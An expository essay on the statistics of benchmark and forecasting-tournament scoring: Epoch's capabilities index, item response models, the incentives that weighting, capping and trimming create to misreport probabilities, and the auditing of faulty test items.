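A steep slope does not prove that a benchmark is better. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive within a narrow range of ability. Varying the difficulty more while keeping the number of questions the same widens that range but makes the test less precise at each level.

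Weighting may matter little for the overall ranking. *Messier* (2026) gave every task the same discrimination and still ordered models much as Epoch's index does. Ho and colleagues re-estimated the rate of AI progress 100 times, removing a random set of benchmarks each time. The median estimate was 0.54 units per year, compared with 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. But this tested the long-term trend, not the order of closely ranked models. The top ten models at the time were within 0.2 units of one another, which is less than five months of progress.

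Epoch's published 90% intervals are also wide compared with such gaps. For four leading models from 2024 and 2025, they were about three to five points wide on the current scale, while GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points.

Epoch AI says that adding a model or benchmark can change other models' scores even when their own results stay the same. The choice of data also matters. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds benchmarks, drops eight that humans find easy, and treats each reasoning setting as a separate system. Its values differ from Epoch's. Epoch instead uses a model's best score on each benchmark, which favors models with results at more settings.

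The single scale can also give a low index value to a model that is excellent in one field. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognizing places in images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

Developers could raise their models' index scores by training for influential benchmarks. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared models' estimated abilities on benchmarks whose results AI companies publish and on benchmarks whose results they don't. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to less than three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps this large (average p = 0.22). With only 19 benchmarks, the test could have missed a moderate amount of gaming.

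### Weighting forecasts

Forecasting tournaments have the same reason to weight questions, because some reveal more about skill than others. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues adapted item response theory to 241 people's forecasts on 133 questions from a geopolitical tournament in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*. Their model accounts for questions getting easier as the deadline approaches, so an early mistake counts less than a late one.

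The model's ranking differed considerably from a ranking by average Brier score. Lower Brier scores are better, so a Spearman correlation of −1 would mean complete agreement. The correlation was −0.43 with the average Brier score and −0.84 with the median, which suggests that the model gives less weight to a forecaster's worst misses.

Merkle and colleagues then estimated some forecasters' abilities from ten forecasts each and compared the results with estimates from 66 other questions. The correlation was 0.73 for the model's ability estimates and 0.48 for Brier scores. But each correlation compares a measure with itself on different questions. If the model gives bold forecasters higher estimates, and people are consistently bold or cautious, its estimates will be stable even if they don't reflect accuracy.

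The model does reward boldness, and Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that it does not always reward honest probabilities. It converts the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome into a position on the normal curve, *z*, and ability depends on a weighted sum of these values. With the question's weight held fixed, a forecaster who believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p* can expect

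*q* × *z*(*p*) + (1 − *q*) × *z*(1 − *p*) = (2*q* − 1) × *z*(*p*)

If someone believes an event is 60% likely, the expected value is 0.05 for reporting 60% and 0.47 for reporting 99%. It keeps rising as the report approaches 100%, so anyone who thinks an event is more likely than not has an incentive to claim near certainty.

#### A weighted Brier score

Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, built the Brier score into the model to avoid this problem. Their measure of ability depends on a sum of Brier scores, each weighted by its question's discrimination. Across 157 questions, discrimination ranged from 0.04 to 10.43 and averaged 2.29. The most heavily weighted question therefore had 2.9% of the total weight, compared with 0.6% under equal weighting, and about 260 times the weight of the least heavily weighted question.

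They used results from the first three years of the tournament to predict 130 forecasters' Brier scores in the fourth. The weighted measure explained 39% of the variance, past Brier scores 37% and Merkle and colleagues' measure 7%. Weighting by discrimination therefore did little to improve predictions of later accuracy. Merkle and colleagues' measure was by far the worst at predicting Brier scores, although it was the best at predicting its own later values.

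A weighted Brier score rewards honest forecasts only if the weights do not depend on the outcomes. Bo and colleagues estimated the weights after the questions had resolved, and surprising outcomes tended to lower them. The 22 questions that the model fitted poorly had an average discrimination of only 0.3. They included 13 of the 32 questions on which the status quo changed, but only 7 of the 120 on which it did not.

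Suppose a surprising event halves a question's weight, and a forecaster believes that such an event has a 20% chance. The forecaster can expect the best weighted score by reporting

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) = 11%

The method therefore works better for studying past forecasts than for awarding prizes. Organizers who want to weight contest questions should set the weights in advance.

### Limiting extreme results

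Capping the loss on a single forecast also weakens the incentive to be honest. Suppose a tournament never gives a log score below −4.61, the score for giving the actual outcome a 1% chance. A forecaster who believes an event is 98% likely has an expected score of −0.098 if they report 98% and −0.092 if they report 100%. Claiming certainty gives a better expected score than honesty for any belief above about 97%.

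Capping the probabilities themselves is safer. If the organizers treat every forecast above 99% as 99%, and every forecast below 1% as 1%, the forecaster who believes 98% still does best by reporting 98%. However, a justified 99.9% then scores the same as a justified 99%.

Trimming, which removes extreme results, can favor the worse forecaster. In the earlier example, 30 independent events each have a 95% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 99% and a rival always says 90%. The rival has the better expected log score, but the bolder forecaster wins 55% of the time. If the organizers drop each forecaster's worst question, the bolder one wins 81% of the time, because trimming removes the kind of miss that reveals overconfidence. The interquartile mean carries a similar risk when failures are rare but important.

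### Auditing faulty items

Evaluators can use statistical models to find faulty items without also using them to weight the remaining ones. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes several methods that use patterns in AI models' answers to choose which items people should review first. For example, a question that weak models solve more often than strong ones may have an incorrect answer key.

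Such a pattern is a reason to review an item, not to delete it. A question may also look faulty because it tests a skill that only a specialized model has, and deleting it would remove the evidence of that skill. In forecasting, an item may have low discrimination because nobody could have predicted the outcome.

Correcting or removing a few items can change a ranking, as in the Astral Codex Ten contest, but it did not in the earlier contamination study of 47 language models.

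How reviewers choose which items to check can also introduce bias. If they check only the questions that the leading model got wrong, corrections can raise its score but not lower it, and the model keeps any points it gained by matching an incorrect answer key. Reviewers can avoid this by selecting questions without looking at which system benefits, and by checking a random sample of the remaining questions.

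### Adding questions where systems differ

New questions provide evidence that can't be obtained by reweighting the old ones. In the 100-question example, A and B differ on ten questions, which split 6–4. If A would win 60% of the questions they differ on in the long run, an evaluator needs about 194 such questions to have an 80% chance of detecting A's advantage. The systems differ on only one in ten ordinary questions, so the evaluator would need about 1,940 ordinary questions. If the evaluator can write questions so that the systems differ on half of them, about 390 are enough, provided that A still wins 60% of the ones they differ on.

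However, the targeted test makes the difference look larger. With the same 60–40 split, A would lead by 10 percentage points instead of 2, because the new test has a smaller share of questions that both systems solve or both miss. The evaluator should therefore report the targeted results separately from the original average.

The evaluator must also choose the new questions by topic or type, without knowing how A and B answer them. Picking questions because the current leader fails them would lower its score even if it were the better system.
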